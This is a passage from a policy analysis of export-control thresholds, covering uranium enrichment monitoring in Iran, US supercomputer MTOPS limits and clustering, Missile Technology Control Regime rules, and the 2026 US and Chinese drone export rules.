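The affair led to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every member state to control exports of sensitive technology and make private trafficking a crime. Poor countries have found this hard to carry out, and people with the relevant skills can still be hired. Kemp adds that if governments do close the black market, the next state may work alone, which is harder to detect. Export controls can therefore help detection most when some illegal trade survives for agencies to watch.

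### Counting material and machines

A limit on plant size would not help now, because the dangerous plants are smaller than the legitimate ones. Wood and colleagues calculate that a centrifuge plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. A limit low enough to ban a cafeteria-sized plant would also ban every civilian one. It is also hard to tell a country to buy its fuel abroad, because even if enriching uranium at home cost three times the market price, the cost of nuclear power would rise by less than 10%, which a government can defend as insurance.

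Inspectors therefore track the material. States without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none has gone missing. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The checks don't physically prevent a diversion, but they are supposed to reveal it early enough for other governments to act. Centrifuges make that harder because a state can turn a large civilian plant to weapons use within days.

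One proposed remedy is for several countries to own new enrichment plants jointly, so that a government that seized one would offend its partners as well as the IAEA. Kemp doubts that offending the partners would add much to the political consequences. The foreign staff could also become hostages, and a member might use the project to acquire better machines than it could build itself.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took another course and limited total enrichment capacity. Its main numbers can be set against what Iran had at other times:

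| | Limit in the 2015 agreement | Iran without the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67%, for 15 years | up to 60% (June 2025) |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, for 10 years | about 19,000 held, not all running (2014) |
| Enriched uranium in stock | 300 kg of uranium compound, about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years | about 9,040 kg of uranium (June 2025) |

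The time a state needs to produce material for one bomb is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the rate at which its centrifuges do it. If the centrifuges are all alike, cutting their number from 19,000 to 5,060 makes the same work take almost four times as long. Limiting the stock to a small amount at a low level of enrichment leaves more work to do. American negotiators wanted the three limits together to keep the time needed to at least a year, which would give other governments time to respond.

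Because a cap on declared centrifuges does not limit undeclared ones, the agreement also let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore. Some proposals for inspecting AI hardware are similar. During the negotiations, Jenkins had asked whether a deep cut in centrifuges was essential if technology limits could never be more than a hurdle. The agreement did not last long enough to settle the question. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits one after another.

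### Iran since the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and press accounts disagree about how much it added to the damage. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* mentions new hits on nuclear facilities, but the same newspaper's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي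 الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

So the bombing appears to have removed most of the enrichment capacity that inspectors knew about, but the uranium is still unaccounted for. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026). Grossi has said the highly enriched uranium could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, though inspectors had not counted it.

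Iran's fourth enrichment plant, which it declared in 2025, is also at Isfahan. Inspectors planned their first visit for 13 June, the day the bombing started, and have still not been inside. The Times of Israel quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In the months afterwards, Iran let them into several undamaged sites, but since February 2026 they have inspected only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA now says it lacks the evidence to conclude that Iran has diverted no material, though it has not reported finding a diversion. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

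Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes suggest what may follow. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which seems to have strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb. In 1987 Iraq began the centrifuge programme that stayed secret until after the 1991 war. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 appears to have ended Syria's programme. Kemp attributes the difference to Syria's dependence on North Korea, which had supplied a reactor that Syria could not rebuild alone. Iran has made its own centrifuges for years, so in this respect it looks more like Iraq, and it would still know how to build a centrifuge hall after bombs destroyed one.

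At the IAEA board's November meeting, Iran, Russia and China said inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, as Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). A day later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let inspectors return without further delay. Meanwhile, the State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

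## Supercomputer export limits from 1993 to 2006

Unlike the basic centrifuge, computers became faster every year, so the United States had to keep raising the speed above which exporters needed a licence. By GAO's count, presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold.

### Why governments controlled fast computers

A fast computer lets weapons designers replace some physical tests with simulations. US officials also listed code-breaking and battle management as military uses. But GAO found in 1998 that nuclear weapons were the only field in which officials had worked out what particular countries could do with computers of a given speed.

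The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had finished that study in June 1998. The department expected China to gain most from faster computers, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. The gain depended on having good test data for the simulations. India and Pakistan had collected such data from their nuclear tests in May 1998, so they could now make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit used in the export rules). A country building its first bomb would gain little, because a personal computer was adequate for the simple designs within its reach.

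During the Cold War, Western governments jointly restricted computer exports through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran it as an informal agreement from 1949, meeting in Paris to decide which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reviews what it achieved. The West kept its lead in military technology, but it is difficult to say how much of that lead was due to CoCom. The head of the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both describe the whole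 lead, only part of which came from the controls.

Soviet industry was bad at using what it obtained. In one case, plant managers made British exporters of chemical equipment rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three turns counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that such inefficiency held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did. CoCom had trouble with cheap computers. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that, as the Economist pointed out, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

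CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a common list of sensitive goods but lets each member decide what to export. The American limits therefore came to depend more on who made the machines. This still favoured the American government in 1998, because US companies dominated overseas sales, their only worldwide competitors were three Japanese firms, and Japan had coordinated its supercomputer controls with the United States since 1984.

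### What MTOPS measured

In 1991 the Commerce Department adopted MTOPS, a rating of how many million operations a computer could theoretically perform each second. In 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS.

A computer's MTOPS rating depended heavily on its processor's clock rate. It left out how long the processor waited for data from memory and how quickly the parts of the machine could exchange results, which often determine how fast a program runs. In December 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The group still considered MTOPS good enough for a single processor. According to GAO, experts in government and industry agreed by 2000 that MTOPS was no longer valid even for individual machines.

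### The four tiers of 1996

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world's countries into four tiers according to the risk of selling to them. Officials considered a country's weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States, among other things. GAO summarised the rules in 1998:

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
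| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Always, with refusal likely |

Until then the general limit had been 1,500 MTOPS. Licences for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

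For tier 3 countries, the licence requirement for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS depended on whether the buyer was military, and exporters had to find this out themselves. That was difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the necessary information. Over the next 21 months American companies sold China 77 machines above 2,000 MTOPS and India 19, all without individual licences. Exporters also illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

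Congress had already passed a defence act in November 1997 that required exporters to report every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and gave the government ten days to object. The act also required the president to justify any rise in the limit by reporting on whether other countries sold comparable machines, all the machines' potential military uses, and what those uses would mean for American security.

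The 1996 numbers came largely from the Stanford University study that GAO criticised for its lack of evidence. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study, which concluded in November 1995 that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997. The Stanford team reasoned that owners begin replacing a computer about two years after it goes on sale, and the manufacturer then loses track of the old ones. GAO also found the team's criteria vague. For example, the number of machines sold before tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The team never estimated what it would cost to keep computers from reaching countries of concern. Officials couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military users if nobody could control machines twice as fast.

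Evidence from abroad suggests that the limits still had some effect in 1998. China had built machines of about 2,500 MTOPS and announced one of 13,000, which American officials could not confirm. India's best machine reached about 2,000. One Energy Department official believed Russia had never built anything faster than that, and various observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West. American exporters reported no tier 3 sales lost to foreign competitors. The Commerce Department dismissed availability from foreign suppliers as a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It also argued that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military uses, but when GAO asked for the research behind that claim, the department cited only the Stanford study.

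### How the limit followed the market

The limit for tier 3 then rose quickly. The figures for early 2000 come from the U.S. Department of Commerce, and the rest from GAO's reports:

| Date | Military users, MTOPS | Civilian users, MTOPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before January 1996 (general limit) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Just before August 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
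| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

A thousandfold increase in eight years is about ten doublings, or one about every ten months. It implies that the limit started near 200 MTOPS in 1993. From the 1,500 MTOPS that applied until January 1996, the limit rose 127-fold in six years, also doubling about every ten months. It rose faster in its last two steps, doubling about every six months between August 2000 and January 2002.

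The administration based these limits on what computer makers were about to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, more than the most powerful computer a Russian or Chinese military buyer could get without a licence in 1996. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001, so the president set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The new limit in 2002 matched the rating of a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

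This procedure kept the limit enforceable but took little account of military uses. A second Stanford study, published in 1998, had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress in August 2000 mentioned 22. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS figure reflected the market and what the administration thought it could control. In April 2001, the Energy Department had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. China could buy machines rated at several times that speed without a licence. Even if they delivered only half their rated speed, they would still exceed the level the Energy Department had identified.

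### Clusters

Buyers could also get around the limit through aggregation, by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. Software splits a calculation into parts, and the machines work on them simultaneously. In May 1999 a technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. The limit of 28,000 that the president announced in August was two-fifths of what people could already assemble from uncontrolled parts, so it had no lead time.

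GAO's December 2000 report included photographs of two clusters, Grendel at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. The Indian cluster is evidence that scientists in a tier 3 country could build one, but GAO gave no speed for either, and the Indian one may have been much slower than 70,000 MTOPS. Another Indian facility was advertising its own design for clusters of workstations joined by commercial networking equipment. The Commerce Department had placed that facility on its list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes.

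Livermore's analysts estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers, and that a cluster performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. The clustering software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students to write programs for it. Livermore warned that a policy that ignored clusters created "a false sense of security".

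Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, agreed that the skills for building clusters existed worldwide, including in China and India, but stressed that running a cluster was harder than building one. A weapons laboratory has hundreds of separate problems to run, and someone has to schedule them and move data between the machines, their disks and the archive. Manufacturers of large computers supply software that automates much of this work, and without that software staff have to do it by hand. Livermore officials thought the manual work would be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

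Clusters were also unsuitable for some work. A calculation that can't be split into parts runs no faster on extra machines, and battlefield systems may need an answer sooner than a cluster can produce it. The president acknowledged in an August 2000 report that a few such applications existed but did not identify them.

None of this shows that a country of concern had used a cluster to design a weapon. In 1998 US agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country had secretly expanded an exported computer beyond the limit, but they had little means of finding out. An inspector visiting an exported computer could confirm that it was still there but could not easily tell what it was doing. By early 2002 more than 700 of these visits in China were overdue.

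### The case for keeping the limits

GAO had found the controls ineffective, but it did not support a higher limit. In August 2002 it called the increase to 190,000 MTOPS premature and challenged the administration's main argument, that computers of this speed would soon be widely available.

The president's report had predicted that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to do so in 2003 or later, and some had no plans because they saw neither the software nor the customers. A market-research firm recorded no shipments of such servers in the first quarter. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying coalition had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. A Unisys executive co-chaired the coalition. The Commerce Department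 could have checked the claim with a formal study of foreign suppliers but told GAO it lacked the resources.

The old limit did not seem to harm American companies much either. In 2001 they applied for 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

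In its defence, Commerce quoted GAO's own finding from 2000 that buyers could cluster slower machines. GAO replied that a cluster was still slower and more trouble than a finished machine, and that the higher limit let countries of concern avoid these drawbacks by buying a finished one. GAO's point is fair, because a control that everyone can evade may still slow people down.

Executive branch agencies disagreed about how much clusters weakened the controls. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match the overall performance of a stand-alone machine, and that foreign clusters did not justify decontrolling every class of fast computer. Other Pentagon officials thought that countries of concern could already build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS. The State Department told GAO that effective control was no longer possible. It argued that most weapons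 design could be done on uncontrolled computers in only slightly more time. Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from central mainframes to networks of linked machines.

The State Department had the stronger argument on nuclear weapons design, because designers can usually wait for a slower machine to finish and the American laboratories had chosen clusters when they could have had any machine. The Defense Department's analysis is a better argument for controlling the few machines that can do what clusters cannot than for a general speed limit. Computer industry experts estimated the market for traditional supercomputers with specialised processors at about 300 a year, few enough for officials to track. But a general speed limit also covered ordinary business servers, and 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs fell at or below 190,000 MTOPS.

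America's partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement cared less about the limits, and most of its 33 members wanted to drop controls on computer hardware altogether. They complained when the United States raised its own limit in January 2002 without their agreement, because theirs remained at 28,000 and American exporters gained an advantage. That December, the members agreed to raise the shared limit to 190,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that computers up to this speed would no longer need an export licence except for embargoed and sanctioned countries.

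### The new measure of 2006

In February 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with a new formula, measured in weighted teraflops, to try to make the rating more accurate. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and the weighting counts some kinds of processor more heavily than others. The State Department had warned four years earlier that a similar measure, adjusted gigaflops, would have the same problems as MTOPS and would favour some manufacturers over others. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress accompanying the change again did not fully address the three subjects the law required.

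A more accurate rating could not stop clustering. Suppose the limit is T, each uncontrolled machine performs at p, and a cluster delivers a fraction e of its machines' combined performance. A buyer then needs

n = T / (e × p)

machines to reach the limit. With T at 28,000, p at 3,500 (one good processor in August 2000) and e at only a third, n is 24. A better measure gives a more accurate value for p, but the buyer can still purchase 24 machines, none of which needs a licence.

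Most of the alternatives that GAO collected in 2000 had the same weakness. The Commerce Department's advisers considered counting processors, so that a computer with eight or more might need a licence, but a buyer could link several smaller computers. They also considered a standard speed test, which would measure a single computer better but would not limit how many someone bought. Another proposal was to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors. This would have closed the loophole of selling a computer with some processors missing for the buyer to add later, but the buyer could still link several fully equipped computers.

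To prevent clustering, a government could have lowered the speed limit until it covered ordinary office computers, but nobody proposed this. It could have restricted networking equipment, but factories around the world made it, and much of the software was free on the internet. It could also have limited the total computing power each buyer acquired, but that would have required tracking cheap machines through chains of resellers to their final owners, and American companies had not managed to keep complete records even for machines above 2,000 MTOPS. Later US rules on AI chips faced the same difficulty, as do proposals to cap AI training that developers could spread over many sites.

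GAO also listed the option of accepting that other countries would get the computing power and preparing for how they might use it. In 1999, Congress had asked the Pentagon for yearly assessments of sensitive technology transfers and possible countermeasures. The Pentagon had not completed them by August 2002, and the law did not require them to cover unlicensed computers, the kind people used to build clusters.

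## Missile and drone export rules set by range and payload

The main international limit on missile exports has stayed at a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms since 1987, whereas the American speed limit for computer exports rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years. The missile limit is part of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of common rules for exporting missiles and the equipment to make them, which the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced in 1987.

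The founders wanted to keep new nuclear states from acquiring missiles that could deliver a bomb. They chose 500 kg because that was roughly the weight of a simple, first-generation nuclear warhead. They chose 300 km because enemies in regions such as the Middle East or the Korean peninsula are close enough that even a missile of that range could threaten each other's cities.

The regime now has 35 members. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have joined partly because membership lends legitimacy to a country's existing missiles. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not members. Israel is not a member either, but it follows the guidelines, according to the Center.

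Members of the regime sign no treaty. NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes the regime as an informal association whose members tell each other which sales they have refused, so that none gains commercially by making the sale instead. The regime's handbook, MTCR (2017), explains that members make joint decisions by consensus but each government issues its own export licences. A single member can therefore block a change to the rules, and the others cannot stop a member from interpreting the existing rules loosely.

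### The two categories

The regime's list of controlled goods has two parts. The first, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also covers their most important subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" these exports whatever their purpose, and members do not export any factories for making these goods.

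Category II covers less sensitive goods, which governments consider case by case. It includes many parts and materials with civilian uses, and complete systems that can fly 300 km but can't carry 500 kg. In the terms used earlier for what thresholds do, Category I is close to a ban and Category II is a filter. Governments also presume they will deny the export of an unmanned system of any size if they have reason to believe the buyer will use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

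The drafters expected some manufacturers to design missiles just below the Category I limits. A missile can usually fly further with a lighter load, so a manufacturer could advertise a Category I missile with a small warhead and claim that its payload was below the limit. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore takes into account whether a missile could carry more over a shorter range. If a missile sold as carrying 400 kg for 400 km could also carry 500 kg for 320 km, it belongs in Category I. Manufacturers can still stay out of Category I by building missiles that really are below the limits. Russia's export version of the Iskander missile, for example, has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg.

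### Classifying an attack drone

Consider an invented one-way attack drone, similar in size to Iran's Shahed-136. It weighs 200 kg at take-off, carries a 40 kg warhead and flies 1,500 km at 180 km/h. A licensing officer in a member state would classify it as follows:

1. The regime covers unmanned delivery systems and excludes manned aircraft. The drone has no pilot, so the rules apply.
2. Its range is five times the 300 km line.
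3. Its stated payload is 40 kg, but the officer must ask what it could carry over a shorter distance. The answer can't be 500 kg, because the whole drone weighs 200 kg. It is therefore not in Category I.
4. A complete unmanned system with a range of 300 km belongs in Category II even if its payload is small. The government considers the sale case by case.
5. If the government believes the buyer wants the drone for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the presumption of denial returns.

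Thirteen of these drones carry 520 kg between them. If air defences shoot down four out of five, the attacker needs 63 to deliver 500 kg. This is aggregation, as with the computer clusters of the 1990s. The regime has no rule against it because it classifies each vehicle separately.

The payload limit still serves the regime's original purpose, because a country can't divide a 500 kg nuclear warhead among thirteen drones. It is much less effective against conventional bombing, where many small explosions may work as well as a large one. Better guidance has also weakened the limit. In 1987 a cheap long-range missile was likely to miss by so much that a small conventional warhead was of little use. With satellite navigation, a 40 kg warhead can be enough to wreck a transformer or a fuel tank.

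### The record on ballistic missiles

The regime's best-known success is the end of the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina began developing in the 1980s with Egypt and Iraq. It was meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km, and much of the technology came from West German and Italian companies. After the regime was formed, the two countries' governments came under pressure to stop the supply. Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. South Africa also gave up its long-range rocket programme before joining in 1995.

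These cases don't prove that the export rules were decisive. Argentina was short of money, had a new civilian government and faced direct American pressure. But the Condor programme depended on foreign suppliers, and denying supplies is most likely to work against such a programme. Kemp's finding that most countries could develop a basic centrifuge alone doesn't easily extend to large rockets, because they have to survive far more violent conditions and their builders have to test them in the open.

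Countries refused by every member of the regime could still buy from North Korea, which learned to copy Soviet Scud missiles and then sold missiles and production technology abroad. Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri are both based on a North Korean design. The regime probably delayed several programmes by years and helped end a few, mostly in countries that had other reasons to stop. It did not stop the states that most wanted missiles and had a supplier outside the regime.

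### Treating large drones as aircraft

In the 1980s few people expected air forces to fly reusable unmanned aircraft that carried heavy loads. The American MQ-9 Reaper is one. It can carry well over 500 kg much further than 300 km, which puts it in Category I alongside ballistic missiles. A fighter jet can carry several times as much, but the regime doesn't cover it because it has a pilot.

American officials wanted to sell more of these drones. They complained that the rules treated a reusable aircraft as a missile, and that China was selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down, including some of its partners in the Middle East. The United States proposed an exception for slower drones, but the members did not reach consensus. In July 2020, the United States reinterpreted the guidelines on its own, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It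 would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, partly to increase sales.

Speed separates the Reaper from most cruise missiles fairly well, but it has little to do with what the regime set out to limit, since a slow drone can still carry the weight of a nuclear warhead for 300 km. Critics also objected to the likely buyers, such as Saudi Arabia, whose air war in Yemen had killed many civilians. Their other main objection was that if the United States could exempt the systems it wanted to sell, Russia or any other member could exempt its own.

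In 2025 the State Department went further and decided to review exports of large military drones much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. By then American companies were developing unmanned jets that would fly faster than 800 km/h, which the 2020 exception would not have covered. Neither decision changed the regime's text.

The comparison with fighters is a good argument, because it is hard to explain why removing the pilot should make governments presume they will refuse a sale that would otherwise be routine. A large drone also needs ground stations, spare parts and trained crews, so the seller keeps some influence after delivery, as with a fighter. But these are reasons to change the rule, and the United States changed only its own interpretation of it. Its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement complained in 2002 when it raised the computer limit without them. Acting alone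 could do more damage in the missile regime, because the presumption of denial depends entirely on members believing that the others will also refuse.

### The American rules of 2026

The Commerce Department licenses civilian drones under separate rules, based on both the 300 km line and endurance, the time a drone can stay in the air at sea level without wind. Until 2026, exporters needed a licence for most countries if a drone could fly out of its operator's sight for an hour or more, or if it could fly for 30 to 60 minutes and cope with gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h).

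In June 2025 President Trump ordered the department to speed up exports of American civilian drones. It first responded with an interim rule (Federal Register, 2026), effective from 20 January. The rule kept the existing endurance limits but let companies export drones in the 30-to-60-minute group to most Wassenaar members without a licence. Previously only Australia, Britain and Canada had qualified. The rule also created a licence exception, with notification and reporting duties, for some cargo and crop-spraying drones that can fly 300 km or more, if the buyer is in a close partner country and the drone cannot carry 500 kg that far.

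The department's reasoning was similar to that applied to the computer limits. It found that consumers could now buy, for much less money, abilities that once gave a military advantage, and that the controls had not kept up. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, wrote that slow American paperwork had led allied buyers to turn to Turkish, Israeli and Chinese suppliers. Turkey is a member of the missile regime, but its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries too little to be in Category I. The department expected the January changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year, so either few American companies were selling such drones abroad or few had applied for licences. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) supports the first explanation, noting that relatively few of the world's leading drone makers are American.

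The larger change came on 13 August, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the wind test. Most commercial drones had been above the old threshold, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. A company can now export a drone with less than three hours' endurance to most countries without a licence, unless another control applies.

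The main threshold for missile controls is a range of 300 km, whatever the payload. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in three hours, which is also the endurance threshold. A drone that cruises at 150 km/h covers 300 km in two hours, so it is still subject to missile controls despite its short endurance. One that cruises at 60 km/h reaches the endurance threshold after only 180 km. A civilian version of the attack drone in the earlier example, with a range of 1,500 km and more than eight hours' endurance, exceeds both thresholds.

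The August rule also keeps strict controls on drones of any endurance that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or precise navigation equipment. The bureau wanted to prevent an adversary from buying a cheap drone to get an expensive sensor that it could not buy separately. The bureau also kept licence requirements for military buyers and uses. A drone that its maker has modified for a military customer may fall under a stricter list if it has even one feature that the civilian version lacks.

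The bureau's claim that foreign drones are widely available is easier to believe than the server forecast that GAO checked in 2002, because Chinese companies already dominate the world market for small drones. An American licence requirement on a drone with an hour's endurance therefore mostly affects which country the buyer orders from. Commercial motives were also plain, since on the same day the president announced tariffs of 100% on imported drones that weigh more than 25 kg or have thermal cameras, and 25% on most others, as Mondaq reports.

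### China's rules of October 2026

Beijing's export rules may matter more than Washington's because Chinese companies make so many of the world's drones and drone parts. On 19 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), the customs administration and the equipment department of the Central Military Commission published new rules. They take effect on 18 November, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

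The ministry also drew a line at three hours. It used the same pair of tests as the old American rule, with three hours in place of one, and kept the wind test that the Americans had just dropped:

| Drone | United States before 2026 | United States since August 2026 | China from 18 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endurance of 30 minutes to 1 hour | Licence for most countries if it withstands 25-knot gusts | No national security control | Simpler certificate if it withstands 25-knot gusts |
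| Endurance of 1 to 3 hours | Licence for most countries | No national security control | Simpler certificate if it withstands 25-knot gusts |
| Endurance of 3 hours or more | Licence for most countries | National security control | Licence |
| Range of 300 km or more | Missile controls | Missile controls, with an exception for some partners | Licence |
| Spraying tank | Missile controls above 20 litres | Missile controls above 20 litres | Licence above 80 litres |

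*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, describes the simpler certificate, which exporters get by registering the details before each shipment. A ministry spokesperson quoted by IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, said that some formerly advanced drones are now mass consumer products. The United States made nearly the same argument, but China drew a more cautious conclusion from it. Chinese officials will still have a record of every sturdy two-hour drone that leaves the country legally, whereas an American exporter can send one to most destinations without a licence.

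The certificate may not help American customers. On 5 August the ministry had ordered strict case-by-case reviews of listed drone items bound for the United States and excluded them from simplified licensing (MLex, *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US*, 2026). Beijing described the order as a response to American measures against China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Export controls on drones therefore also serve as a bargaining tool, and a buyer's access can depend as much on a trade dispute as on the drone's capabilities.

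### From whole drones to parts, buyers and uses

Much of the Chinese announcement concerns parts. It requires a licence for autopilots specially designed for drones, drone engines with a continuous output above 16 kilowatts and small turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust. It also covers certain high-power electric motors, their speed controllers and large carbon-fibre propeller blades. Controlling parts makes sense when a country can assemble its own drones, because a limit on finished aircraft doesn't stop it from importing engines. MTCR documents have always listed components as well as missiles, but the Chinese rules extend to lower-end equipment that also has many uses on farms and building sites.

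Three of the Chinese provisions address weaknesses that the regime's main threshold doesn't. One covers radio equipment specially designed for export-controlled drones that lets a single ground station direct more than ten of them, and another controls the technology for flying drones in groups. These two provisions limit the use of many drones together only when the drones coordinate. An attacker who programs each drone separately and launches them together needs neither the radio equipment nor the group-flight technology.

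The third provision requires exporters to declare goods whose specifications come close to a controlled level, even if they fall short of it, according to etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service. Customs can hold a shipment while it questions the declaration. A motor just under the rule's 3-kilowatt level still needs no licence, but it is harder to ship unnoticed.

The American rule of August took a different approach to parts. It removed national security controls from many minor parts because the bureau saw no significant military value in them, and focused on the sensors and on military buyers. Both governments now rely more on knowing who will use a drone and for what. This lets them allow exports of a drone to a surveying company while blocking the same model for an army, which limits on range or endurance cannot do.

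American computer exporters in the 1990s had trouble telling whether a Chinese customer was military. The problem is harder with small drones, which are cheap, numerous and easy to resell. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026), from a Ukrainian defence news site, reports that some Chinese products already reach Ukraine through intermediaries in Poland, the Czech Republic and elsewhere. It predicts that the new rules will bring Ukraine delays, extra checks and higher prices, while Russia may obtain the same parts with Beijing's approval.

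## Cheap attack drones and onboard AI in current wars

Armies now use two kinds of cheap drone for attacks they used to make with missiles, shells and aircraft. Both carry far less than the missile regime's 500 kg threshold. The long-range kind is a small unmanned aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there. Most are based on Iran's Shahed-136. The short-range kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target by video.

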